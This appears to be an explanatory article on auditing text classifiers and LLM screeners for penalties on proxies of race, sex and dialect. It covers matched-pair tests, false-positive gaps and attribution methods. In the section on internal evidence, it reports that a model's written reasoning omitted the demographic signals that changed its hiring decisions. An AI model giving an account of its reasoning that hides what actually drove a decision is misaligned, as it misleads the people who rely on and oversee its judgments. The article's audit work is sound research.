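# Auditing classifiers for penalties on proxies of protected attributes with feature attribution and ablation

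## What a proxy penalty is and why removing names does not remove it

Text classifiers are programs that sort written material. Websites use them to pick out abusive comments, and employers use them to screen résumés. Increasingly, these classifiers are large language models that receive a prompt and return a verdict. The classifier scores each text, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision, such as whether a comment stays up or an applicant gets an interview.

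Law and company policy forbid or restrict unequal treatment based on race, sex, religion, age or disability, which are called protected attributes. A classifier can treat people unequally on these grounds without receiving the attribute as an input, because many other details in a text correlate with it. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit et al., 2026) describes a résumé screening system, since given up by Amazon, that was trained on data from years of mostly male hiring and learned to mark down terms and experiences more common among women. Such a term is a proxy, and the shift it causes in the score against the person is a penalty, whether or not there is a good reason for it.

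Most people first try to remove a proxy penalty by deleting names and pronouns from the text before classifying it. This helps, but much less than one would hope.

### From text to decision

A neural text classifier cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer of the network recomputes these lists, so that each token's numbers come to depend on the words around it. The numbers the layers produce are called activations. The classifier multiplies the final activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The sum is a logit, a raw score that can take any value, and an S-shaped function converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, write this calculation as $\hat{y} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h})$,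 where $\mathbf{h}$ holds the final activations, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function.

Many platforms have moderated comments with Perspective API, a free scoring service. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as one rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Chance and Chang report in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) that the service is being phased out and that platforms are turning to language models given a written policy in the prompt. They audited several such models, including Google's ShieldGemma, which takes a comment and a policy on hate speech. ShieldGemma computes logits for "Yes" and "No" as the next token and converts them into a probability that the comment breaks the policy. Chance and Chang counted any probability above 0.5 as a violation.

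Chance and Chang tested ShieldGemma on 300 posts containing slurs. More than half used reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection. When Chance and Chang added a line to the policy saying that reclaimed use is not a violation, ShieldGemma's average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 on the reclaimed posts and by 0.06 on the derogatory ones. Shifts of that size can change the decision on a comment near the cut-off, so even a small penalty can silence someone.

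Tan, Khoo and colleagues built a typical hiring set-up in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026). They gave a language model a job description and a résumé, asked for a mark from 1 to 100, and shortlisted every résumé that reached the highest mark for that job. The mark serves as a score, although it is a number the model writes out rather than a logit or a probability. Under a rule like this, losing one point can keep an applicant off the shortlist.

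### Two conditions for a proxy

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines proxy use as a single computation inside the model that both is strongly associated with the protected attribute and has a causal influence on the output. The paper's running example is a bank that decides on home loans in a place where some zip codes are mostly white and others mostly Black. If the bank lends only in the mostly white zip codes, zip code stands in for race and meets both conditions.

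A proxy must both be associated with the protected attribute and influence the decision. Suppose the bank keeps every applicant's zip code on file but decides by income. Anyone could guess race from the file, but a different zip code would not change any decision. Suppose instead that the bank lends only in one white and one Black zip code because both are suburbs. The zip code then determines every decision, but the test the bank applies ("is this one of our two suburbs?") carries no information about race.

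Trained models rarely contain a perfect stand-in for anything, so Datta and colleagues turn both conditions into quantities. They measure the association between an intermediate result $X$ and a protected attribute $Z$ as

$$d(X,Z) = 1 - \frac{H(X \mid Z) + H(Z \mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

where $H(X \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ for someone who knows $Z$, and $H(X,Z)$ is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when each fully determines the other. It runs in both directions on purpose. Given enough inputs, the data as a whole will predict almost any attribute, and a one-way measure would condemn nearly every model ever trained.

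Influence is how often the model's decision about a randomly drawn person changes when only one intermediate result is replaced with that of another random person. A model has proxy use when some intermediate result passes a chosen threshold on both measures.

One experiment used the Adult dataset, which has roughly 48,000 records of people's circumstances and whether they earn more than 50,000 dollars a year, and treated the income prediction as a loan decision. After the gender column was removed, a decision tree trained on the remaining data split first on relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife", which indicate gender.

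Definitions of a proxy differ. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which, and considers only variables that the protected attribute affects as possible proxies. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) objects that a proxy need not be an effect of what it stands for. For example, an employer who wants staff with low healthcare costs can ask who is willing to gather shopping carts. Good health contributes to both the willingness and the low costs, but neither causes the other. The two conditions of Datta and colleagues cover this case without requiring a causal graph, which auditors seldom have.

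Under the causal approach, withholding a proxy from the classifier is enough to stop discrimination based on that proxy, provided the proxy has no effect on the other inputs. The name on an ordinary CV more or less meets this condition, but the person's sex does not, since it can affect the clubs, hobbies and wording in the rest of the CV.

### Bias in Bios

The classic demonstration with text is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It used 397,340 English biographies from the Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each biography opened with a sentence giving the person's occupation. The researchers removed that sentence and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. The most common of the 28 occupations was professor (118,400 biographies), and the least common was rapper (1,406). One classifier used only which words occurred, another averaged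 word vectors, and the most complex was a recurrent neural network, which processes the words in sequence.

"Bias in Bios" measured bias as a gap in true positive rates, which is the percentage of women in an occupation whom the classifier correctly assigns to it, minus the same percentage for men. With names and pronouns in the text, the word-occurrence classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it classified correctly.

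De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted each subject's first name and the words *he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs* and *ms*. This narrowed the gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. But some occupations kept very large gaps, and the classifiers still tended to do worse for whichever sex was rarer in an occupation. The correlation between the gap and the share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74 for the word-occurrence classifier, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for the neural network. A separate network, trained to guess gender from the scrubbed text, was right 68.2% of the time on a sample where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers compare the deletion to hiding auditioning musicians behind a curtain, when the jury can still guess their gender from the sound of their shoes.

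To find out which words revealed a person's gender, the researchers looked at attention weights, which set how much each word counts in the summary the network uses to make its prediction. In the gender classifier, *women, husband, mother, woman* and *female* consistently got the most weight. The researchers then compared an occupation classifier trained on the full text with one trained on scrubbed text. The second put more weight on *women* in every occupation, and the other words showed a similar pattern.

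This is good evidence of association but only suggestive evidence of influence. A large attention weight shows that a word entered the calculation, but not that the prediction would have been different without it. Nobody in this study tested that by deleting *women* and counting the changed predictions. Some of the remaining gap may also arise because men and women in the same occupation specialise in different things.

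*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) still uses the dataset. It reports an overall gap of 6.05 percentage points for the language model Llama 3.1 but a root-mean-square gap of 28.5, which suggests that gaps in particular occupations are wide even though the overall gap is modest.

### Why a longer deletion list does not settle it

Extending the list to words like *husband* and *mother* may not remove the signal either. Alexander and colleagues tried a longer list, which included kinship terms and words like *sorority*, on 8,992 recommendation letters for a medical residency programme. They converted every male term to its female counterpart, and classifiers trained on the result predicted the applicant's sex with up to 68% accuracy. Always answering "male" would do as well, because 69% of the letters concerned men. Macro-averaged F1 is the better evidence here because it gives both sexes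 equal weight. Alexander and colleagues emphasise this measure and conclude that prediction stays better than chance. Words such as *emotional* and *humanitarian* were associated with women. Removing the most predictive words and retraining lowered accuracy by at most 5.5% and macro F1 by at most 2.7%.

In a more controlled test, Leininger and colleagues paired 30 anonymous job profiles with 40 names and had language models write a German résumé for each combination. Then they deleted the names, reduced gendered job titles such as *Beraterin* to a common form, and trained a simple word-based classifier on what was left. The classifier could still reliably separate the résumés written for women's names from those written for men's, because the models' choices among formally neutral synonyms differed slightly. The difference between résumés for Turkish and German names was much weaker. Here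 the name did affect the other inputs, because a model had written the whole résumé with the name in its prompt, so deleting the name afterwards did not remove its influence.

Leakage of this kind meets only the association condition. Whether it keeps anyone from getting a job depends on the screening model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) shows that redaction works when the name is the only signal of gender. It reports that a female name raised a candidate's rating by 0.139 points, and that redacting the name removed 0.135 of this. The CVs were otherwise word for word the same, so after redaction nothing remained to distinguish men from women.

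When a résumé signals gender in more than one way, the name accounts for only part of the effect. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymous résumés, with identical work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, honorific, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five language models estimated a salary for each version, and the estimates averaged 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. A follow-up on 300 résumés varied the wording separately from the name, honorific and pronouns. Where the name, honorific and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. The wording was deliberately stereotyped, so the split will differ for real applicants.

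Tan and colleagues used résumés without names. To 100 neutral résumés, they added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes in Singapore, which made 4,000 variants. The models they tested could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from these additions alone. Across 18 models, résumés with the markers of Chinese men most often ranked highest, and those with Indian or Malay markers tended to rank lowest. When résumés differed only in the stated language, which no job asked for, the version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models they tried. The markers therefore meet both conditions for a proxy. However, they were deliberately crude, and the results measure how vulnerable the models are rather than how often real applicants lose out.

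The penalty can also fall on an unexpected group. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took résumés without names and added one line stating membership in a college's alumni network. The models they tested favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

Deletion is hardly an option with comments, because a dialect runs through the whole text. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a study in which classifiers labelled tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. In another study it cites, four systems correctly classified at most about 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs, but handled harmless swearing almost perfectly. The problem is therefore with words that belong to particular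 communities, rather than with bad language in general.

### Features, attributions and ablations

Deletion fails because nobody can list in advance everything a classifier has learned to use. An auditor with access to the activations can instead look for what the classifier uses.

Auditors look for features. A feature is a learned unit inside the model, or a direction (a fixed combination of many units), that responds to some pattern in the text. A single feature might activate on *sorority*, *netball captain* and the name of a women's engineering society, and so cover many words that a deletion list would have to include separately. Auditors often extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Statisticians also call the columns of a table "features", but "input fields" is a less confusing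 term for them.

An attribution is an estimate of how much each word, input field or feature contributed to a score. An ablation is an experiment in which the auditor sets one feature to zero or a reference value while the classifier runs, leaves everything else alone, and measures the change in the score.

Suppose a résumé that mentions a women's chess club gets an interview probability of 0.46, below the cut-off of 0.5. Attribution traces much of the shortfall to a feature that responds to women's organisations. The auditor sets that feature to zero and runs the résumé again. If the probability rises to 0.53, the feature was keeping this applicant below the cut-off. If it stays at 0.46, either the attribution was wrong or other parts of the network compensated for the feature's removal.

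Changing the college on a résumé can show that the college affects the score, but not why. Howard and Georgetown may differ in prestige as well as in the race of their students, as Karvonen and Marks concede. Their best evidence that race contributed to the effect came from inside the models. They found directions for race using an unrelated set of texts, and when they neutralised those directions, the college effect shrank.

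The auditor also can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal the penalty. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, and the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

A model's decisions can also look even across racial groups when the model uses race or a proxy for it. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that hides its use of race by making offers to people who would probably turn them down. Suppose half the applicants in white zip codes and half in Black zip codes are keen to borrow, and the bank offers loans to the keen applicants in white zip codes and the reluctant ones in Black zip codes. Both groups get offers at the same rate, even though the bank is using zip code as a proxy for race to decide who gets them.

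Auditors can gather internal evidence only if they have access to the model's internals, which a service that returns only scores does not provide. A feature may also respond to more than the auditor's label for it suggests. Finding a gender feature is not enough on its own to show a penalty, because the feature may never affect the score, just as a bank may keep a zip code on file and ignore it.

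### Gap, cause and justification

An audit has to establish whether there is a gap in scores between groups and what causes it, and these questions call for different evidence. Comparing scores between groups, or between texts that differ only in a signal of group membership, shows whether there is a gap. Attribution and ablation help identify the cause, which may be a proxy, real differences in what people wrote, or both.

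Measurement cannot settle whether the cause of a penalty is justified, and the courts have their own tests for it. Datta and colleagues designed their method to report proxy uses and let a person decide whether each is acceptable. In a set of Japanese credit records, their decision tree relied on whether the applicant had a job, which had some association with gender but which a lender has an evident reason to ask about. Tan and colleagues meet the same difficulty with "Robotics Club", one of their markers for men, since a recruiter could fairly read it as a sign of technical interest. They think relevance is unlikely to fully explain their result, partly because the ranking of the groups stayed similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations.

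## Measuring the score gap with matched inputs

The auditor first checks whether there is a score gap to explain. To do this, the auditor prepares matched pairs of inputs that are alike in everything relevant to the task but differ in a signal of group membership. The classifier scores both inputs in each pair, and the auditor averages the differences.

In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested one such pair on toxic-bert, a public toxicity classifier. A sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman got a toxicity probability of 0.68, and replacing "Christian" with "Muslim" raised it to 0.90. A site that removes comments scoring above 0.70 would remove only the second. A single pair is weak evidence because swapping almost any word changes the score slightly, so auditors use hundreds or thousands of pairs. Sabadin and colleagues recount that researchers proposed artificial test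 sets for this purpose in 2018, after showing that classifiers can learn to associate identity words with abuse.

### The average gap and the error-rate gap

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two members of pair $i$, where $b_i$ carries the signal of the group under study and $a_i$ that of a reference group. If $s$ is the score and there are $n$ pairs, the average gap is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(s(b_i)-s(a_i)\bigr)$$

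A positive gap disadvantages the group if the score measures toxicity, and a negative gap disadvantages it if the score measures suitability for a job. The 95% confidence interval is $\bar{d} \pm t\,s_d/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $t$ is about 2 in a large sample. Keita and colleagues used this interval for their salary estimates. Pairing makes the interval narrower because résumés vary widely in quality, and subtracting one score in each pair from the other removes most of that variation.

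People experience the decision, however, and not the score. In moderation the error that silences someone is a false positive, a flag on a harmless text. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, compare its frequency between a dialect and Standard American English:

$$\Delta\text{FPR} = \text{FPR}(b) - \text{FPR}(a)$$

Here FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that the classifier flags.

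The average score gap can be large while the gap in false positive rates is small, and vice versa. Suppose the cut-off is a probability of 0.5 and writing in dialect raises the score of every harmless comment from 0.10 to 0.30. The average gap is 0.20, but no comments are removed. Now suppose that, out of 100 harmless comments, 90 keep their scores and the other ten go from 0.49 to 0.51. The average gap is only 0.002, but the false positive rate rises by ten percentage points.

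Kim and colleagues found a real example in LatentGuard, a filter that screens prompts sent to image generators. Its score measures similarity to a list of harmful concepts and is not a logit or a probability. The filter blocks prompts that score above about 9.01. Rewriting harmless prompts in Chicano English raised the average score by 0.77, and rewriting them in Singaporean English raised it by 0.78. The false positive rate rose by 4.83 points for Singaporean English but fell by 0.96 points for Chicano English, a change small enough to be chance. An auditor should therefore report both the score gap and the false positive gap, and should report the false positive gap at several cut-offs if the platform might change its own.

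Some classifiers give only a yes or a no, so the gap is computed from counts of their answers. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked language models whether to call back job candidates, using pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White. GPT-3.5 gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It called back only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

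McNemar's test checks whether so uneven a split could be chance. It uses only the pairs with different answers:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

With $b=953$ and $c=443$, the statistic is about 186, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. Because the four pairs from each job posting are not fully independent, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings 2,000 times, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

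An average can also be near zero because large differences cancel. If one applicant gains ten points from a change of name and another loses ten, the average gap is zero. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, deal with this by also averaging the size of each difference and ignoring its sign:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|s(b_i)-s(a_i)\bigr|$$

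This measure has the opposite weakness because random variation can only increase it. The auditor therefore needs to know how much the output changes when the group stays the same.

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four language models write nearly a million summaries of résumés on which only the name varied. They ran every version twice to get a baseline for how much the summaries vary when the name stays the same. Average length and tone barely differed between groups. But the wording changed slightly more when the name changed than when the same name was rerun, and the larger differences in how the summaries judged a candidate did not consistently favour any group. A comparison of group averages would miss these differences, although they could still put an individual applicant at a disadvantage.

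### Choosing the signal

Names are the easiest signal to swap without changing the rest of the input. But a classifier that ignores names may still lower the score of an application that mentions a women's club, so a test that swaps only names can miss penalties on proxies. Names also suggest income and education, and a particular name may have its own effect on the score. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group so that no single name could determine the result. Pronouns indicate gender more clearly than names do, but they don't indicate race, and a test with only *she/her* and *he/him* misses nonbinary applicants.

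Colleges, clubs and hobbies are closer than names to the proxies that worry auditors. Unlike names, though, they may be relevant to the job, and the model may not recognise the group they signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group signalled by each résumé in a sample of those they had used. The models almost always recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but recognised Native American versions only 48% of the time and White versions 8%. A small gap for Native American applicants may therefore mean that the models missed the signal, not that they treated those applicants fairly.

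In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) varied the strength of the signal. They wrote community activities and interests for five groups in Australia at three levels of obviousness, and kept the stated language the same throughout. All the models recognised every group at the most obvious level, but recognition at the least obvious level ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. A test with only the most obvious signals would have missed this difference.

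Dialect is the hardest signal to isolate because rewriting a prompt in dialect changes many words at once. The classifier may react to the dialect itself or to any text unlike its training data. To separate these effects, Kim and colleagues added random misspellings to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, according to an independent measure of meaning. They then subtracted the effect of the misspellings from the effect of the dialect.

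The results differed by filter. For NSFW-T, an open-source filter, misspellings left the false positive rate almost unchanged, while Chicano English raised it by 28 points, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain the increase. For LatentGuard, African American English raised the false positive rate by 4.29 points, but misspellings alone raised it by 3.09. Most of the 4.29-point increase may therefore have little to do with the dialect.

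Hiring audits need the same kind of control. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four models that rank résumés by similarity to a job posting. Changing the name to one associated with another race or sex pushed an average of 46% of the top five résumés out of the top five. But swapping one White woman's name for another, or adding a few typos, sometimes disturbed the ranking about as much, so part of what looked like discrimination was instability in the rankings.

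### Moderation audits with real and artificial texts

Real texts show how people write, but they seldom come in matched pairs. Ghimire ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity probability was 0.279 for the first group and 0.148 for the second. For a separate label, "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. At every cut-off except the extremes, the classifier flagged a larger share of the tweets in African American English.

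The two sets of tweets were not translations of each other, so they may have differed in subject or in how much people swore. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, and a statistical model had assigned the dialect labels. The benchmark shows a large gap between the two sets, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from dialect.

Having people label the tweets would only partly help. In an experiment that Sabadin and colleagues describe, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. If annotators mislabel harmless dialect as offensive, the classifier's wrongful flags on those tweets count as correct and are left out of the false positive rate.

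In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) audited five moderation services: Perspective API, Google's and OpenAI's services, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They used about 544,000 texts like those in comment sections and 24,000 longer ones, mostly film and television summaries, and tagged those related to any of nine identity groups. For services that return a flag, they divided each group's false positive rate by the overall rate, so that 1 means parity. For services that return scores, they did the same with median scores on harmless texts.

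Every service did noticeably worse on at least one group, though not always a marginalised one. On the longer texts, Claude wrongly flagged about 8% overall but about 25% of those related to men. OpenAI also did worst on texts related to men, wrongly flagging them at 5.05 times its overall rate, compared with 2.96 times for Claude. But OpenAI's overall rate was only about 3%, so the absolute difference was smaller. All the services did badly on texts related to non-Christian religions. Perspective API came closest to parity across both kinds of text. Its worst ratio was 1.58, for LGBT content in the comment-style texts, while Google's reached 3.58 on the longer texts.

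Most of these texts were not matched either. Films about men may contain more violence, which was the most common theme for most services when the researchers read a sample of wrongly flagged summaries. One of the seven datasets avoids this problem by putting different identity words into the same short phrases, such as "hug gay" and "hug male". OpenAI's service wrongly flagged almost none of these phrases for seven of the groups, but it flagged harmless phrases with LGBT terms at 3.59 times the overall rate and those with terms for straight people at 1.83 times. OpenAI had trained its classifier on similar templates, so the low error rates for those seven groups may not carry over to ordinary writing.

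Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite 4,616 harmful and harmless prompts in five English dialects. NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. The rate was almost the same for Indian English as for Standard American English, and 7.5 points lower for Jamaican English. OpenAI's service showed almost no change on harmless prompts, but its detection rate for harmful ones was 3.1 points lower in African American English and 4.6 points lower in Jamaican English. The direction of the bias therefore depends on both the filter and the dialect. No native speakers checked the rewrites, which may exaggerate or misuse features of the dialects.

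Auditors can cover far more dialects by using written rules to convert texts. In *DIA-HARM*, Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) used 189 grammatical rules to convert texts into 50 varieties of English, then tested 16 detectors of disinformation, rather than toxicity. On human-written texts, the detectors' F1 scores fell by 1.4% to 3.6%. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, so the drop does not show whether the detectors flagged honest speakers more often or missed more false claims. The rules also cover grammar but not subject matter or spelling, and they sometimes produce phrases like "Our democracys are", which looks more like a mistake than a dialect feature. Such texts can reveal whether a detector is fragile, but they are weak evidence of what happens to particular speakers.

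### One input at a time or side by side

An auditor can have the classifier score each text separately or show it both members of a pair together. Kondapally and colleagues did both, using 2,019 tweets in African American English and Standard American English equivalents written by crowd workers. Three language models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, rudeness and laziness. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they generally gave the standard versions higher scores on good traits and lower scores on bad ones, though many of the differences were small. When they rated both versions together, the gaps grew for most traits. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap relative to its spread grew by 52%. The increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

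This suggests that scoring texts one at a time can understate the bias of a system that ranks people against each other. But Chen and Xiao show that a side-by-side test can also produce a false gap. They had nine models pick the better of two résumés that were identical except that one included a paragraph on activities and interests. When the models had to choose, they mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also tended to prefer résumés with the extra paragraph, especially an ethnically neutral one. In forced choices against an Anglo version, the impact ratio (the ratio of selection rates) was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models chose a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared.

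The two results are compatible. Kondapally and colleagues asked for a rating of each tweet, so the models could rate both the same. Dialect also affects a whole tweet, while the paragraph on interests is a small part of a résumé. The safest course is to copy the format of the system under audit, show each pair in both orders, and accept ties unless the real system doesn't allow them.

### Why hiring audits disagree

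The hiring audits point in several directions. All those below kept the candidates' qualifications the same.

| Audit | What differed | Output | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Names | Callback, yes or no | White and male names with GPT-3.5; Black and female names, or neither, with later models |
| Keita and colleagues | Names, pronouns, affiliations, wording | Salary estimate | Men with all five models; race varied by model |
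| *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* | Names | Rating | Women |
| Tan and colleagues | Languages, activities, hobbies | Mark from 1 to 100 | Chinese men most often |
| Chen and Xiao | Activities and interests | Mark from 0 to 100 | No clear winner |
| Seshadri and colleagues | Names, in some tests also activities | Rank by similarity to the job | Varied by model |

The age of the model explains some of this. GPT-3.5, from 2023, was the only one of the 14 models in the callback study that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when aligning the newer models.

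The models' age can't be the whole explanation, because Keita and colleagues also tested newer models, and these still gave men higher salary estimates, by 756 to 2,715 dollars on average. DeepSeek models appear in both studies. One favoured women by 2.12 points in callback decisions, and one estimated higher salaries for men. This may be because a salary estimate is a prediction of what the market pays, and the market pays men more, whereas a callback decision is a preference between candidates. Neither study tested this explanation.

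Stereotyped wording also widened the gap in the salary study. When the researchers held the wording fixed, a male name, honorific and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as a senior HR expert. So the wording explains part of the disagreement, and the role in the prompt explains some more of it. Telling the models to judge by the name alone usually widened the gap, even though the prompt contained the same full résumé.

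Chen and Xiao, like Tan and colleagues, used résumés without names, but only Tan and colleagues found a consistent ranking of groups. Their study varied the languages an applicant spoke, which Chen and Xiao deliberately held fixed, and its top-mark shortlist magnified small differences. In Chen and Xiao's study, the average gap between minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. The ranking of groups by how often they got the top mark changed from model to model, and the uncertainty was too wide to support a conclusion. Their yes-or-no test was no more sensitive, because most of the models shortlisted everybody.

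A finding of no gap applies to real use only to the extent that the test resembles it. The callback study gave each model a short profile and a bare job posting, and Karvonen and Marks found that adding realistic hiring context can make gaps reappear. An employer should therefore test its screening model with the prompt, job descriptions and selection rule it uses in practice.

### From a gap to its cause

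Even a well-matched pair of inputs doesn't establish why their scores differ. One of the harmless prompts that Kim and colleagues tested describes a boy on a skateboard. NSFW-T gave it a probability of 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with misspellings and 0.92 in African American English. The filter may penalise the dialect, but the African American English version also calls the boy's jump "sick". The filter may have reacted to that word, to slang in general, or to an association it had learned with Black speakers, and each cause would need a different repair.

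More pairs of the same kind would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. A gap of zero doesn't rule out a proxy either. A hiring model could lower the score for women's clubs and raise it for women's names by the same amount, so a résumé with both would score the same as a man's. To tell which concept changed the score, the auditor has to trace the score to particular words and then to the features inside the model that respond to them.

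## Attributing the score to words and input fields

If the word "sick" raised the skateboarding prompt's score, deleting it should lower the score. Input attribution applies this test to every word of a text or every input field of a table.

Auditors commonly use occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values. These methods can disagree about the same word because each compares the text with a different alternative.

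### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one word, runs the classifier again and records the drop in the score:

$$a_j = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus j})$$

Here $f$ is the score, $x$ is the full text, and $x_{\setminus j}$ is the text without word $j$. A positive value means the word raised the score.

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives the comment "As a Muslim I hate Mondays" a probability of 0.62, and the site removes anything above 0.5. The auditor deletes each word in turn:

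| Word deleted | New probability | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| hate | 0.24 | +0.38 |
| Muslim | 0.31 | +0.31 |
| Mondays | 0.70 | −0.08 |
| As, a, I (each) | 0.62 | 0.00 |

"Hate" contributed most to the score, but removing either "hate" or "Muslim" would have kept the comment up. "Mondays" has a negative attribution because it makes the comment look more harmless.

These numbers do not show whether the classifier penalises Muslims in particular or any mention of religion. If it penalises any mention, deleting "Christian" from "As a Christian I hate Mondays" would lower the score just as much. To compare the groups, the auditor has to swap the word instead of deleting it. If the Christian version gets 0.40, the classifier penalises the Muslim version by 0.22 more.

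Occlusion relies on the classifier treating a text with a missing word like any other text. Part of the change in score may instead come from the broken grammar of a text like "As a I hate Mondays". Occlusion also relies on each word affecting the score independently. In the example, the attributions of "Muslim" and "hate" add up to 0.69, which is more than the whole score. If deleting both words lowers the score by only 0.57, to 0.05, then the separate attributions count part of their joint effect twice.

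The opposite error, understating a penalty, is worse for an audit of proxies. Suppose a résumé mentions a women's college and a women's chess club, and gets an interview probability of 0.44. Deleting either one raises the probability only to 0.45, because the other still signals the applicant's sex. Deleting both raises it to 0.56. Occlusion gives each item an attribution of −0.01, so an auditor who deletes one item at a time will miss the combined penalty of 0.12. It is therefore worth deleting related words together as well as separately.

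### Gradients and integrated gradients

Occlusion needs a separate run for every word, whereas a gradient method can cover the whole text with one pass forward and one pass backward through the network. The numbers that stand for a word when it enters the network are called its embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one of these numbers changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products for the word:

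$$a_j = \sum_d e_{jd}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{jd}}$$

where $e_{jd}$ is the $d$-th number in the embedding of word $j$. The result estimates how far the score would fall if the word's embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the score keeps changing at its current rate all the way.

Neural networks rarely behave so simply. Suppose a comment contains three insults, and one would have been enough to bring the toxicity probability close to 1. With all three present, the score is on a flat part of its curve, so the gradients are close to zero and the method attributes almost none of the score to the insults.

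Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline text, often a blank one, to the real text:

$$a_j = \sum_d (e_{jd}-e'_{jd})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(e'+\alpha(e-e')\bigr)}{\partial e_{jd}}\,d\alpha$$

$e'$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. Averaging the gradient between them captures changes in the score that the gradient at the real text can miss. For example, suppose the only input is the number of insults, and the score rises steadily from 0 to 1 with the first insult and then stays there. At three insults the gradient is 0, but the average gradient between zero and three insults is 1/3. Multiplying that average by three gives 1, the full rise in the score.

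The attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the text's score and the baseline's score. The method assumes that the baseline is neutral, which is hard to check, and that scores along the path from the baseline to the text are meaningful. Halfway along that path, the classifier receives an embedding midway between the baseline's and that of "Muslim", which corresponds to no word in its training data.

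### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a text, the method imagines adding the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score when a given word arrives:

$$\varphi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ is a set of words already present, and $v(S)$ is the score with only those words.

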